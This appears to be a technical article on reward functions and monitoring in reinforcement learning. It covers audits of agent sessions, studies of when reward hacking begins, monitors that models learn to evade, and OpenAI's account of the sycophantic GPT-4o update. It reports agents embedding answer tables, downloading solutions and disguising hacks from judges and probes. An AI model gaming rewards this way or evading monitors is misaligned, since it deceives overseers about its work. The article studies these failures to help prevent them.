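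Next, the engineer should check how many drives reach the destination, which this reward does not measure, and watch a few drives with high smoothness and low progress. If those cars are parked, the reward function rewards parking too much. The engineer can then add a parked car and a normal drive to the test suite as a new pair.

A module's share of the reward can differ from its influence on learning. GRPO, for example, compares each attempt only with the others in its group, so a module that gives every attempt in the group the same amount has no influence, however large the amount. Both groups below average 5 for progress and 9 for smoothness, so their module curves look identical.

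| | Progress in four attempts | Smoothness in four attempts | What training encourages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 9, 9, 9, 9 | only progress |
| Group B | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 6, 8, 10, 12 | only smoothness |

An engineer can measure each module's influence by dividing its covariance with the total by the variance of the total. These fractions add up to 1. In group A, progress has a fraction of 1 and smoothness has 0, and in group B the values are reversed. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) similarly recommends, based on a series of small training runs, checking what each term contributes and not just its coefficient, because a term that varies a lot can dominate the sum even with a small weight.

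### Setting alarms

A large run has too many curves for anyone to watch, so engineers set alarms. The most reliable alarm goes off when a module returns a value that is outside its specified range or is not a finite number. It should check every value, because one impossible reward among thousands hardly changes the average.

An alarm might go off when progress supplies less than half of the reward. Penalties complicate this calculation because they reduce the total. If progress adds 10 points and penalties subtract 9, the total is 1 and progress's share is 1,000%. Dividing by the sum of the absolute values, 19, gives a more useful share of 53%.

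Alarms for sudden jumps compare each new value with the curve's recent average and usual variation. The threshold has to suit the number of comparisons. With 147 environments, four curves in each and 200 training steps, that number is 117,600. If the noise follows a normal distribution, a threshold of three standard deviations produces about 320 false alarms, while five will probably produce none. Real rewards have more extreme values than a normal distribution, so the engineer should set the threshold from earlier runs.

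A jump alarm can miss slow changes. If progress falls from 8 to 5 over 300 steps, it loses only 0.01 points per step, and a recent average falls along with it. Comparing the curve with its value 100 steps earlier would show a one-point loss.

For language models, engineers often monitor simple features of the output, such as its length. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) acknowledges that this helps with known weaknesses but argues that addressing them one at a time is unsustainable. The survey describes methods that monitor the grader instead. One makes controlled changes to the model's outputs during training to test whether the score changes with features that should not matter. Another flags outputs whose representation inside the reward model lies unusually far from the rest.

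### A measure outside the reward

Alarms on the reward's modules cannot detect a decline in task performance that none of the modules measures. To detect it, engineers need a measure of the task that is not part of the reward.

Verma describes a case much like the car's. A language model with 4 billion parameters learned to answer questions using a search tool. Its reward combined five terms: overlap with the correct answer, a bonus for answers supported by the retrieved text, and penalties for too many searches, repeated searches and malformed commands. At step 1,000 the training score was about 0.50 and looked healthy, but accuracy on separate test questions had fallen from 26.8% at step 500 to 19.9%. The model had learned to score well on the other terms without answering correctly. At step 1,302 the run collapsed, with the model producing overlong outputs. Verma doubled the length limit,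 but the run collapsed again at step 1,416.

The repair was to make the other terms depend on correctness. With F for the overlap with the correct answer, A for the sum of the other four terms and σ for the logistic function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, the new reward is

R = F + F · σ(F) · A

When the answer is completely wrong, F is 0 and the other terms add nothing, while for a completely right answer they count at 73% of their value. On a task where almost every answer is wrong, F stays at 0 and the model can't learn anything from the other terms.

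The outside measure needs enough test cases to detect such a fall. With 500 questions, the difference between 26.8% and 19.9% has a standard error of about 2.7 percentage points, so a fall of 6.9 points is hard to explain by chance. With 36 questions, the size of an early test set in Verma's project, the standard error is about 10 points, so the same fall could easily be noise.

A run with a flat reward curve may still be learning. Verma found that reward curves trailed the model's real ability by roughly 50 to 100 steps. But the curve can also be flat because all attempts in each group score the same, in which case GRPO learns nothing from them. Plotting the share of such groups helps distinguish the two cases.

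### Auditing the sessions of Avalon-M1

Summary curves can look normal while individual sessions go badly wrong. Zarov and colleagues therefore audited the sessions in the Avalon-M1 run. Every one to three days, they ran an audit round covering 10,000 to 100,000 sessions across the 147 environments. A program extracted each session's tool results, rewards, errors and reason for ending. The team then ran four kinds of checks.

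| Check | What it looks for |
|---|---|
| Run-wide invariants | more than one final result in a session, results that arrive after the end, rewards that are not finite numbers |
| Health rates | the share of sessions lost to failures of the environment or the infrastructure |
| Signatures | attempts to read the grader's files, recover later versions of the code or download it, and feedback that resembles the reference answer |
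| Scores | many sessions with exactly the same score, and what the three best sessions in each environment actually built |

The invariants need no knowledge of the task, so one program can apply them everywhere. Signatures find only the kinds of cheating already described, while the score checks can also find new ones. A cluster of sessions at one exact score often points to a constant-answer floor, and the highest-scoring sessions show what training is about to reinforce. Inspecting three sessions per environment means reading at most 441 per round, which is feasible even when the round covers 100,000 sessions. The team confirmed every finding in the raw logs before acting on it.

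The best session's score was sometimes implausibly high. In an environment where agents had to write a C compiler, one scored 1,247, while the best honest score was 289. Its program contained a table of the expected outputs for the public test programs. The graders already ran altered copies of those programs to catch such tables, but the alterations changed only names and spacing, so the table matched all 518 copies. When Zarov and colleagues altered the code more deeply, the table failed on 98.6% of the copies. They regard generating new test programs for every build as the complete fix.

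### What the audits found

During the run, Zarov and colleagues merged 305 fixes in 114 environment repositories. The table shows how many environments needed at least one fix of each kind. Many had several kinds of problem.

| Problem | Environments |
|---|---|
| Feedback, metadata or error messages revealed the answer or hidden tests | 60 |
| Technical failures ended sessions | 49 |
| The environment graded repeat submissions again | 48 |
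| The grader made mistakes, or the task was broken | 34 |
| Input that earned no grade ended the episode | 24 |
| Agents working in parallel interfered with each other | 24 |
| Checks blocked honest work, or the system hid results | 23 |
| Constant answers earned much of the score | 16 |
| Programs supposedly written from scratch used existing tools | 15 |
| Agents could recover the solution from files, code history or the network | 14 |
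| The reward itself paid for the wrong thing, such as more tool calls | 11 |
| Language-model graders failed | 11 |
| The list of tasks was faulty | 3 |
| Programs contained tables of answers | 2 |

Many of these faults did not involve a clever agent. The most common was a grader that revealed too much. One public coding environment, for example, listed every hidden test by name after each failed submission. The repaired version reports only whether the solution is correct, the score and some counts.

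The team had audited the environments before training, but many kinds of fault first appeared in the agents' sessions. Zarov and colleagues conclude that the policy's behavior exposes faults more thoroughly than any other audit. But by the time anybody sees a fault this way, training has usually rewarded the policy for exploiting it at least a few times.

When a session fails for technical reasons, the system can drop it, which loses some data, or return a zero, which the learner treats as a real grade. These zeros can make training favour the wrong behaviour when the failure rate depends on what the agent does. Suppose careful solutions earn 0.8 and hasty ones 0.6, but careful solutions use more memory and crash 30% of the time. If every crash scores zero, careful solutions average 0.56, so training favours hasty ones. If both kinds crashed 30% of the time, the averages would be 0.56 and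 0.42, and training would still favour careful solutions.

When the team removed one way of getting an answer, agents often found another. In one coding environment, agents could find the original programmers' fix in the project's code history. After the team removed it from the history, 24 of 66 sessions in one audit downloaded the project or the fix from GitHub. Those 24 sessions averaged a reward of 0.58, while the other 42 averaged 0.05, so the 24 earned 87% of the total reward. Some tasks need to download software, so the team could not always cut off the network entirely and instead wrote rules for which addresses each task could reach.

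Zarov and colleagues recommend enforcing the property that matters instead of blocking each trick. For example, if a program has to be written from scratch in Rust, the environment should check its source and build, because watching it run can miss a borrowed library inside it. Some stricter checks also blocked legitimate programs, so the team recommends measuring the effect of such checks on real sessions.

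All of this comes from one developer's own account. The counts include only the faults that the audits found, not those they missed. The account also does not report how much of the reward during training came from faulty grading, or how the model would have turned out without the fixes. The counts are best read as a list of places to look, with the leaks and technical failures near the top.

### When does hacking begin?

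Studies of reward hacking define its onset differently. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) places it at the first training step where at least half of the attempts are hacks. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) mainly counts a model as hacking once its hacks outnumber its correct answers. By either definition, hacking grows for some time before its onset.

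A simple model shows how long that can take. Suppose 1% of attempts are hacks and every training step multiplies the odds of a hack by 1.05. Hacks then reach 50% of attempts after about 94 steps. At the beginning, a batch of 256 attempts contains only two or three hacks. If a hack earns 1 point and an honest attempt earns 0.3 on average, the hacks raise the batch's average reward by 0.007, which nobody would notice on a curve. But they are among the highest-scoring attempts, so somebody who reads the top few would probably see one.

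The growth rate matters as much as the starting point. If hacks start at 0.1% of attempts but their odds grow by 10% per step, they make up half of all attempts after about 72 steps, sooner than in the first example. This may help explain why Deng and colleagues found that a model that hacked more often before training did not necessarily reach the onset earlier.

To test detectors of reward hacking, researchers need training runs in which they know when the hacking began. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, created such runs by planting a fault in the reward. In rubric-based training, a language model called the judge scores each answer against a rubric, a written list of criteria. Wang and colleagues added 0.5 points whenever an answer had a chosen feature that should not matter: certain words,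 a particular structure, kind wishes or praise of the answer itself. They recorded the score without the bonus separately and did not train on it.

Each of the four features was rewarded with a bonus in two training runs, one on general instructions and one on medical questions. The model hacked the reward in six of these eight runs. On the medical benchmark, it scored 42.8 points before training, 47.4 after training without a bonus, and 36.1 after training with a bonus for self-praise.

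Wang and colleagues dated the onset to the step where the average bonus and the share of high-scoring answers with the feature had both passed their thresholds. The bonus is either 0 or 0.5, so their thresholds of 0.08 to 0.12 for the average correspond to 16% to 24% of all answers receiving it. They tried 12 combinations of thresholds and used the most common result as the reference onset, which ranged from step 68 to step 478 across the six runs. Features that already tended to accompany good answers in the first 60 steps generally took hold sooner. This suggests watching those features first, though six runs is a small sample.

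### How well detectors find the onset

The detectors had access to the prompts, answers, rubrics and training steps, but not the score without the bonus. Most also had access to the total score. One was a purpose-built agent called RHDA, which compares answers from different stages of training, forms a hypothesis about the shortcut and narrows down when it began. Others used Claude Code, a general coding agent, with various models. Two simpler monitors used a language model to judge three answers, including the reasoning behind them, at each of 16 evenly spaced steps. The averages below come from the distances that Wang and colleagues report.

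| Detector | Average error in steps | Largest error | Runs missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RHDA with Qwen3.5-plus | 20 | 82 late | 0 of 6 |
| RHDA with Qwen3.5-397B | 28 | 84 late | 0 of 6 |
| Claude Code with Qwen3.5-plus | 33 | 104 late | 0 of 6 |
| Claude Code with Sonnet | 45 | 136 late | 0 of 6 |
| Claude Code with Opus | 46 | 180 early | 0 of 6 |
| Claude Code with Haiku | 70 | 302 early | 0 of 6 |
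| Simple monitor | 72, in the runs it detected | 146 early | 3 of 6 |
| Simple monitor that also sees the score | 100, in the runs it detected | 188 early | 3 of 6 |

RHDA's largest errors are less serious than they look. They occurred in the run that rewarded a particular structure, where the onset ranged from step 301 to step 443 depending on which of the 12 threshold combinations was used. Both of RHDA's estimates fall within that range.

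The simple monitors probably missed the shortcut because a polite ending or a little self-praise looks harmless in a single answer and becomes suspicious only when it appears in more and more answers. The monitors' small samples do not fully explain the misses. If 20% of answers contain the shortcut, a sample of three has about an even chance of including one. But in most runs the shortcut spread to many more answers within 100 steps of the onset, so later samples almost certainly contained it.

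However, RHDA and the coding agents worked from the logs of finished runs. They could compare step 70 with step 400, which a detector in a live run cannot do at step 80. Their errors therefore measure how accurately they can date the start of hacking after a run has ended, and a live alarm would probably come later. Hacking occurred in every run in the comparison, so the results also give no false alarm rate.

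A measure outside the reward helps only if it does not share the reward's weakness. In Wang and colleagues' results, the model trained to praise itself on general instructions scored 10.5 on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers, while the model trained without a bonus scored 8.5. On a benchmark of precise instructions, the self-praising model scored lower, at 23.7 against 33.3. Wang and colleagues suspect that Arena-Hard's judge also favors the shortcuts.

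### When the monitor feeds the reward

Subtracting points whenever a monitor flags a hack turns the monitor into another reward module. The agent can then raise its reward either by hacking less or by hacking in ways that the monitor misses.

A fall in the monitor's alarm rate can mean either that hacking has become rarer or that the monitor is missing more of it. Suppose 40% of attempts are hacks and the monitor catches 90% of them, so it flags 36% of attempts. If hacks later rise to 60% of attempts but the monitor catches only 10% of them, it flags just 6%.

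Wong and colleagues studied how often this happens. They trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, on coding, medical chat and short biographies, three tasks with known loopholes. They used two kinds of monitor: judges, which are language models that read the output, and probes, which are small classifiers that read the trained model's internal activations. They ran each experiment ten times.

In the coding task, simple penalties from either kind of monitor failed to prevent hacking in most runs. When the monitor was a judge, the model learned to present its hacks in ways the judge tended to accept. When the monitor was a probe, the model first used hacks that the probe already missed, and later its activations shifted so that the probe gave lower scores. According to Wong and colleagues, Baker and colleagues (2025) had already shown that penalising hacks visible in a model's chain of thought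 can leave the hacking in place and make the reasoning less honest.

A monitor's accuracy before training poorly predicted how well it worked. Wong and colleagues built artificial monitors by adding random errors to the correct answers. At 70% and 90% accuracy, these matched or outperformed real monitors that had been at least as accurate before training.

Their reward for the coding task helps explain why. A program earns 0.5 points for compiling and 3 for passing the tests, and the model solves about 35% of the problems honestly. Assume that the penalty is 3 points, which reproduces the researchers' own estimates for a monitor with 90% accuracy:

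- hacking earns 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8
- an honest attempt earns 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25

Honest work earns more reward than hacking as long as the monitor's accuracy stays above about 83%, assuming its mistakes are random. A real monitor might catch 90% of hacks overall but only 30% of those written in a certain style. Hacking in that style would then earn 3.5 − 0.3 × 3 = 2.6, so training would make the style more common and the monitor's accuracy would fall.

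Four judges did about equally well on a fixed test, but the more capable ones generally lost less accuracy during training. Reasoning before the verdict improved one judge and made another worse.

Weak or rare penalties did not stop the hacking, while strong ones suppressed it more often but made the monitor a larger part of the reward, which increased the model's incentive to evade it. Wong and colleagues measured the penalty's relative size by dividing its average by the rest of the reward in the first 20 steps, which any team that logs its reward modules can do. In the most extreme setting with a probe, the model degenerated into giving only wrong answers in 40% of runs, because these let it keep the probe's score low.

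Teams can also drop flagged attempts from training instead of penalising them. When probes flagged the attempts, this prevented the shift in the model's activations, although hacks that the probes missed continued. Dropping attempts flagged by judges brought no benefit.

Combining the lessons worked better than any simple penalty. In medical chat, the improved monitors reduced hacking to the level of a model trained without the loophole. In the biographies, an improved judge cut the hacking rate by 86 percentage points, but an improved probe cut it by only 9. Wong and colleagues stress that good monitoring cannot replace careful design of the environment. They tested one small model on loopholes they already knew, and an unknown hack in a larger model would be harder to monitor.

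### Watching or acting

If a monitor is kept out of the reward, it stays informative because the agent gains nothing by evading it, but the run keeps rewarding the hack. Including the monitor in the reward can correct the agent at once, but may also teach it to evade the monitor. In one of Wong and colleagues' coding runs, the model made 256 attempts at each of 400 steps, which gave it 102,400 chances to learn what the monitor misses.

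A third possibility is for people to respond to the alarm by pausing the run, repairing the reward and continuing from an earlier checkpoint, a saved copy of the model. This applies much less pressure, since a run might have five such pauses instead of 100,000 penalties. Some pressure remains, because a team that restarts until the alarm stays silent will eventually keep a run whose hacking the monitor can't detect.

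Training has to resume from a checkpoint saved well before the alarm. In the earlier example, where the odds of a hack grow by 5% per step, an alarm at 20% comes about 66 steps after hacks passed 1%. If training went back only ten steps, the model would still hack in about 13% of its attempts. Repairing the reward would probably stop the hacking eventually, but given the displaced hacks in Avalon-M1, it seems wise to test the repair against similar shortcuts first.

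If a team puts a monitor in the reward, it should keep another measure out of the reward. A second judge may not be independent enough. When Wong and colleagues' model learned to evade one judge, that judge's accuracy fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three judges the model had never trained against fell by 30% to 34%. For code, additional hidden tests are a better choice, because an output that persuades a judge does not make a wrong program pass them.

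Teams can also try to avoid the onset of reward hacking by choosing a different training recipe. Deng and colleagues recorded 325 training runs on programming problems and built a simulator from a small number of them. For each problem, the simulator tracks the probability that an attempt will be a correct answer, a hack or something else. It draws simulated attempts, updates the probabilities by rules learned from real runs, and repeats this until hacks reach half of all attempts. Running the simulation many times gives a range of likely onsets, which is useful because two runs of the same recipe can differ widely.

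For eight recipes that the simulator had not seen, its prediction of the median onset was off by 11.3%, compared with 23.5% for the median of five runs of the real recipe. Deng and colleagues also used the simulator to choose the order of the problems, which let the model train 96.6% longer before the onset. But the method needs a detector that already recognises the hack. They tested the method on only two loopholes, and the new recipes drew on the same pool of problems as the earlier ones.

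Wong and colleagues found that 60% of unmonitored runs hacked on an easier set of problems, compared with 100% on the hard set. They recommend easier problems or a curriculum, which usually means going from easy to hard. Deng and colleagues, however, found that going from easy to hard made hacking worse. The results are compatible, because Wong and colleagues changed the difficulty of the whole set and did not test the order. A team that adds easy problems should therefore spread them through the run, so that the model can still earn reward without hacking when it reaches the hard ones.

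## What is watched after the agent is deployed?

Training usually ends before an agent is deployed. The policy then stays fixed, so the reward is no longer needed for learning. Engineers can keep running the reward modules to measure whether the agent still meets each goal. For example, a module that subtracted 50 points for each simulated collision can count collisions on a real road.

A fixed policy can't learn to evade the measures used to monitor it, as it could during training. But it has already adapted to the weaknesses of the reward modules. If a self-driving car's collision module detected only contact with the front bumper during training, the car may have learned to scrape along other vehicles, and the same module will miss those scrapes on the road. At least one measure should therefore come from outside the reward, such as repair bills.

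Some modules also lose the exact inputs they had in simulation. A simulator provides the car's exact position and what it is touching, while a real car has to estimate both from sensors. Engineers need to test each module again with the real sensors, including in conditions that the simulator left out, such as heavy rain.

The agent can also change the world it works in. Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, call this exogenous feedback. One of their examples is Los Gatos, California, where navigation apps sent so many drivers along a short cut that suburban roads became congested. Each driver's predicted travel time might have looked fine while residents could hardly leave their street. Gilbert and colleagues distinguish this from behaviour feedback, in which developers use data from deployment to update the policy, as chatbot developers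 regularly do.

### Goals as run-time measures

Chan and colleagues took the utility functions in GO4RES from work on self-adaptive systems, which reconfigure themselves when conditions change. While such a system runs, a program reads the sensors, computes the utility function for each goal at the bottom of a KAOS tree, and works up the tree to determine which higher goals the system currently meets.

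Chan and colleagues illustrate this with a rover's speed, which a monitor can compare with an operating limit, and its GPS distance from the destination. In an invented example, the rover has to travel 100 metres without exceeding 2 metres per second. It normally drives at 1 metre per second, and after a minute its wheels start to spin in mud.

| Time | Speed at the wheels | Distance left | Progress in the last 30 seconds | Within the speed limit? | Making progress? |
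|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 s | 1.0 m/s | 70 m | 30 m | yes | yes |
| 60 s | 1.0 m/s | 40 m | 30 m | yes | yes |
| 90 s | 1.0 m/s | 38 m | 2 m | yes | no |

At 90 seconds the rover fails one of two subgoals joined by an AND, so it fails the parent goal too. Unlike a summed reward, the monitor can apply AND strictly, because it doesn't have to produce a single number for a learner. The rover's software could then switch to a lower gear, choose another route or call an operator.

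During training, the reward only had to increase as the distance shrank. But a distance of 70 metres is normal after 30 seconds and worrying after five minutes, so the monitor also needs a threshold and a time window. Here it raises an alarm if the rover gets less than 15 metres closer in 30 seconds, half the expected progress.

A shorter window would react sooner but cause more false alarms. If each GPS distance has an independent error with a standard deviation of 3 metres, the difference between two readings has a standard deviation of about 4.2 metres. With a 10-second window and a 5-metre threshold, a rover driving normally would set off the alarm in about 12% of windows, compared with about 0.02% for the 30-second window.

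The rover example is an illustration, and Chan and colleagues report no measurements from a deployed system. GO4RES itself works only at design time, but a team that has built a goal tree for the reward already has most of what it needs for a run-time monitor.

### From watching to stopping

Mallozzi and colleagues proposed using MOVEMO's monitor as a "safety envelope" that would detect anomalies and prevent dangerous actions. They left this as future work, so the TORCS results do not show whether it would be effective.

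An envelope needs different states from a reward. The reward model has a state for damage, and a penalty is still useful to a learner after the car has hit something. A monitor must act before the damage happens. At 100 km/h, a car that brakes at 8 m/s² needs 48 metres to stop, so the monitor would have to intervene at least that far from a stationary obstacle. MOVEMO's states for nearby cars might be a starting point, but their boundaries would have to be based on braking distances rather than on what helps the agent learn.

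The monitor also needs a safe action to substitute for the agent's. Braking is reasonable for a car approaching an obstacle, but it doesn't help one stuck against a wall. An agent trained without the envelope may behave strangely once the envelope starts overriding its actions, so engineers should test the two together.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI changed the mix of rewards used to train GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT and had hundreds of millions of users. The updated model flattered users and agreed with them too readily, a fault known as sycophancy. It also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

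OpenAI published a short account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and then a longer one on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The programmer Willison (2025), who had called the short account "relatively thin", compared the longer one to a good outage postmortem, the analysis engineers write after a service fails.

OpenAI trains such updates with several reward signals. These measure whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (OpenAI's written description of how its models should behave), and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data.

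OpenAI often tests small adjustments separately and then combines them. It reports that each change in this update had looked beneficial by itself. A small calculation with invented numbers shows how such changes can still do harm together. Suppose that a candid answer and a flattering one compete for reward, and that two changes both add reward modules. (OpenAI names only one new signal, so the other changes may have worked differently.)

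| Reward mix | Candid answer | Flattering answer | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward | 0.8 | 0.5 | candid |
| Original + change A | 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2 | 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1 | candid |
| Original + change B | 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 | candid |
| Original + A + B | 1.5 | 1.6 | flattering |

Each change removes part of the candid answer's lead of 0.3, but only the combination reverses the order. Software engineers call this a regression, meaning that something that used to work stops working after a change elsewhere. They usually guard against it by rerunning the old tests on the complete new version. For a reward, developers can score a stored set of candid and flattering answers with the final mix after every change of weight. This test needs no training run, but it helps only if the set includes flattering answers.

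### Why the checks missed it

OpenAI's offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. But none of the evaluations used to decide on deployment measured sycophancy, even though the Model Spec explicitly discouraged it and the company had discussed the risk for some time. A list linking each requirement to a test would have shown that the sycophancy test was missing.

OpenAI also ran an A/B test, and the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. But OpenAI's measures in these tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, and the update had trained the model to earn better feedback of this kind. A good result was therefore partly a sign that training had worked, and weak evidence that the answers were better. The test also used side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, which a flattering model might improve as well.

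The A/B test probably had enough users to detect a rise in sycophancy. Suppose 5% of the old model's answers were sycophantic and 8% of the new model's. Comparing about 1,050 answers from each model would detect this difference 80% of the time, at the usual 5% significance level. Even a small test could supply that many answers, but somebody had to rate them for sycophancy.

Some of the expert testers who talked to the model before launch said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Sycophancy was not on their list of things to look for, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the good metrics and launched the update, a decision it later called wrong. The account leaves out how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out well, so it is hard to know how much weight their warning deserved at the time.

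OpenAI began releasing the update to users on Thursday, 24 April and finished the next day. It then monitored early usage, user feedback and internal signals, and by Sunday it was clear the model was not behaving as intended. That night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, which reduced much of the harm without retraining. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI could take both steps without knowing which change was responsible.

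### What OpenAI established and what it supposed

OpenAI's accounts are good evidence of what the company did and observed. They are weaker on the cause.

| Statement | How firmly OpenAI makes it |
|---|---|
| The update added a reward signal from user feedback | stated as fact |
| Offline evaluations generally looked good, and no deployment evaluation tracked sycophancy | stated as fact |
| Several changes, each good by itself, combined to cause the fault | an "early assessment" of what "may" have happened |
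| Together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check | a belief |
| User feedback amplified the shift | "likely" |
| Memory made the sycophancy worse | seen in some cases, with no evidence of a broad effect |

In the short account, OpenAI is less cautious and writes that it focused too much on short-term feedback and did not fully account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. This fits the longer explanation, since a user may enjoy praise today and regret the advice next month. But neither account describes repeating the training without the feedback signal to see whether the sycophancy disappears, which would settle the question. Repeating it without each of the other changes would show whether the combination mattered.

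OpenAI promised to treat problems with hallucination, deception or personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B test looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy evaluations, give more weight to hands-on testing, and in some cases let volunteers try a model before release. It admitted that its release notes had said too little. It had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, but it promised to describe even small updates and their known limitations in future.

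### Reward Reports

Gilbert and colleagues had already proposed a standard document for this kind of information. A Reward Report describes what a system optimises, why, and how that has changed. Its authors revise it for as long as the system is in use. It has six sections:

1. System details: who runs the system, and since when.
2. Optimisation intent: the goal, the measures inside the reward, the measures outside it, and known failures.
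3. Institutional interface: whom the system affects, and how they can object.
4. Implementation: the reward formula, its inputs, the algorithm and the data.
5. Evaluation: the tests before deployment, and how far their results apply afterwards.
6. Maintenance: how often to review the report, which events trigger an earlier review, and a log of changes.

The second section separates "performance metrics", which feed the reward or help designers tune the system, from "oversight metrics", which people watch but do not optimise. If OpenAI had listed its measures this way, thumbs-up feedback would have moved from the oversight list to the performance list in April 2025, or at least appeared on both. A reviewer could then have asked which measures were left to check the model independently.

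The most detailed example concerns Project Flow, a research platform for controlling traffic with reinforcement learning. The deployment is hypothetical. In it, California's transport department uses an agent to advise self-driving cars near a motorway exit, so that they smooth out stop-and-go traffic. The reward at each step is

r = 25 − |25 − v| − 0.1 · Σ max(1 − h, 0)

where v is the speed of the traffic in metres per second and h is each controlled car's gap to the vehicle ahead, in seconds. The constant 25 rewards the agent for avoiding collisions, because a collision ends the simulation and with it the stream of rewards. The last term penalises cars that follow too closely, but only slightly: it takes 20 cars at half a second's distance to cost as much as slowing the traffic by 1 metre per second.

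Nothing in the formula distinguishes diesel vehicles from others, and the invented change log shows how that becomes a problem.

| Version | Date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8 October 2020 | Designers draft the report after tests in simulation |
| 0.2 | 1 January 2021 | Deployment begins, with a review every six weeks |
| 0.3 | 14 February | Real results fall short of the simulation, so designers extend the simulated road from 500 to 800 metres |
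| 0.4 | 1 April | Officials notice that the agent holds back diesel vehicles, and start to measure their numbers |
| 0.5 | 15 May | Far fewer diesel vehicles use the exit; nobody changes the system |
| 0.6 | 12 June | Residents complain about diesel vehicles on their streets, and officials set up a task force |

The log helps officials connect the complaints with the behaviour they saw in April. But 72 days pass between the first observation and the emergency meeting, even though the relevant measure moved in May. The report lists a "significant" shift in an oversight metric as a trigger for review, but leaves the agencies to agree on what counts as significant. A numerical threshold would have been more useful, such as a 20% fall from the level before deployment.

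Changes in these measures also need careful interpretation. The report treats high throughput as good and high congestion as bad. When diesel vehicles avoid the exit, both their throughput and their congestion fall, which looks like a problem on the first measure and an improvement on the second. The vehicles are now on residential streets, which neither measure covers.

Even this short example contains errors. One section places the first record of the diesel problem in version 0.3, but the log places it in version 0.4. The report also lists 1,800 steps of 0.2 seconds in a simulated hour, but the correct number is 18,000. A team could avoid some of these errors by generating the formula, weights and dates from the code's version history and writing only the reasons by hand.

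### Records of real systems

The traffic case is invented, so it can't show that a Reward Report prevents anything. Gilbert and colleagues also wrote reports on real systems. One covers BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in August 2022 and planned to improve with users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. Meta's team helped with the report, but as of January 2023 the team had not specified which events would trigger a review or disclosed how often it would retrain the model.

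The BlenderBot report, published more than two years before the GPT-4o update, also contains a warning about thumbs votes. Users gave a thumbs-up to only about 4% of the larger model's messages and marked about 1% as off-topic. Gilbert and colleagues suspected that people mostly voted on exceptional messages, so the votes could be a poor guide to ordinary ones. A reward module built from such votes has the same problem.

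A report on MovieLens, a film recommendation site that the University of Minnesota has run since 1997, documents a real change to a reward mix. Until version 4.0, the site ranked films by the rating it predicted the user would give. It then added popularity:

score = 0.9 × rank of the predicted rating + 0.1 × rank of recent popularity

Both ranks run from 0 to 1, and popularity is the number of ratings in the past ten days. Suppose one film has ranks of 0.95 and 0, and another has 0.90 and 0.60. The old formula puts the first film ahead, while the new one puts the second ahead, by 0.87 to 0.855. The report cites evidence that the change improved user satisfaction as the reason for making it. It also notes that users can rate only films they come across, so the site influences its own data. Counting popularity could strengthen this effect, since a film that appears higher on the page may collect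 more ratings and rise further.

A companion policy paper, *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022), suggests making the reports part of certification, referring to them in the US government's framework for managing AI risks, and using them in Federal Trade Commission investigations. These proposals are not evidence that the reports work.

A team can start with something much smaller, a short record for each change to the reward. For the feedback signal in GPT-4o, OpenAI's two accounts supply enough to fill in part of one:

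```
change:            add a reward signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes
reason:            a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong
weight:            not published
known risk:        votes can favour agreeable answers
outside measure:   none for sycophancy
review trigger:    not published
way back:          restore the previous version, about 24 hours
```

The known-risk entry comes from the account OpenAI wrote afterwards. If someone had filled in that entry before the launch, the empty line for an outside measure would have been hard to overlook. They could then have set the trigger at a rise of three percentage points in sycophantic answers, which comparing about a thousand answers per model would usually detect.

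## Does the discipline improve results, and what does it cost?

A fair test would assign reward designers at random to two groups and give both the same task, simulator and number of hours. One group would work by trial and error, while the other would write specifications and tests first. Researchers would then train agents on all the rewards and compare the agents on a measure that none of the rewards includes, such as accident-free trips.

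Such a study would need about 45 designers per group if trial and error produces a faulty reward 53% of the time and the process lowers this to 25%. That size gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The Lunar Lander study had the right design but only 11 participants, and it tested only one tool, the alignment score. MOVEMO's racing comparison changed what the reward encouraged as well as how it was built. Each of the other available studies covers part of the question.

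### What trial and error produces

Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 reinforcement learning experts, and 92% had designed their most recent reward function by trial and error. To study how this affects reward functions, they used a small grid world called Hungry Thirsty, with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at every step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Its true score, kept separate from the reward, is the number of steps out of 200 on which it isn't hungry.

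A reward function for this task is four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Booth and colleagues compared 5,196 such functions by training Q-learning agents with three discount factors (0.99, 0.8 and 0.5) and two learning rates. They also compared rewards across three deep-learning algorithms. They call a reward overfit if it does better than some other reward in the set-up where the designer tested it but worse than that same reward across a wider range of set-ups.

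Overfitting was common. When the researchers ranked the rewards by the agents' true scores, the rankings from different set-ups were largely uncorrelated. Some rewards did well with a discount factor of 0.8 and badly with 0.99. A designer who keeps whichever reward trains the best agent may therefore have found one that suits the discount factor. Overfitting matters less to a team that never changes its algorithm, but it makes comparisons between algorithms unreliable.

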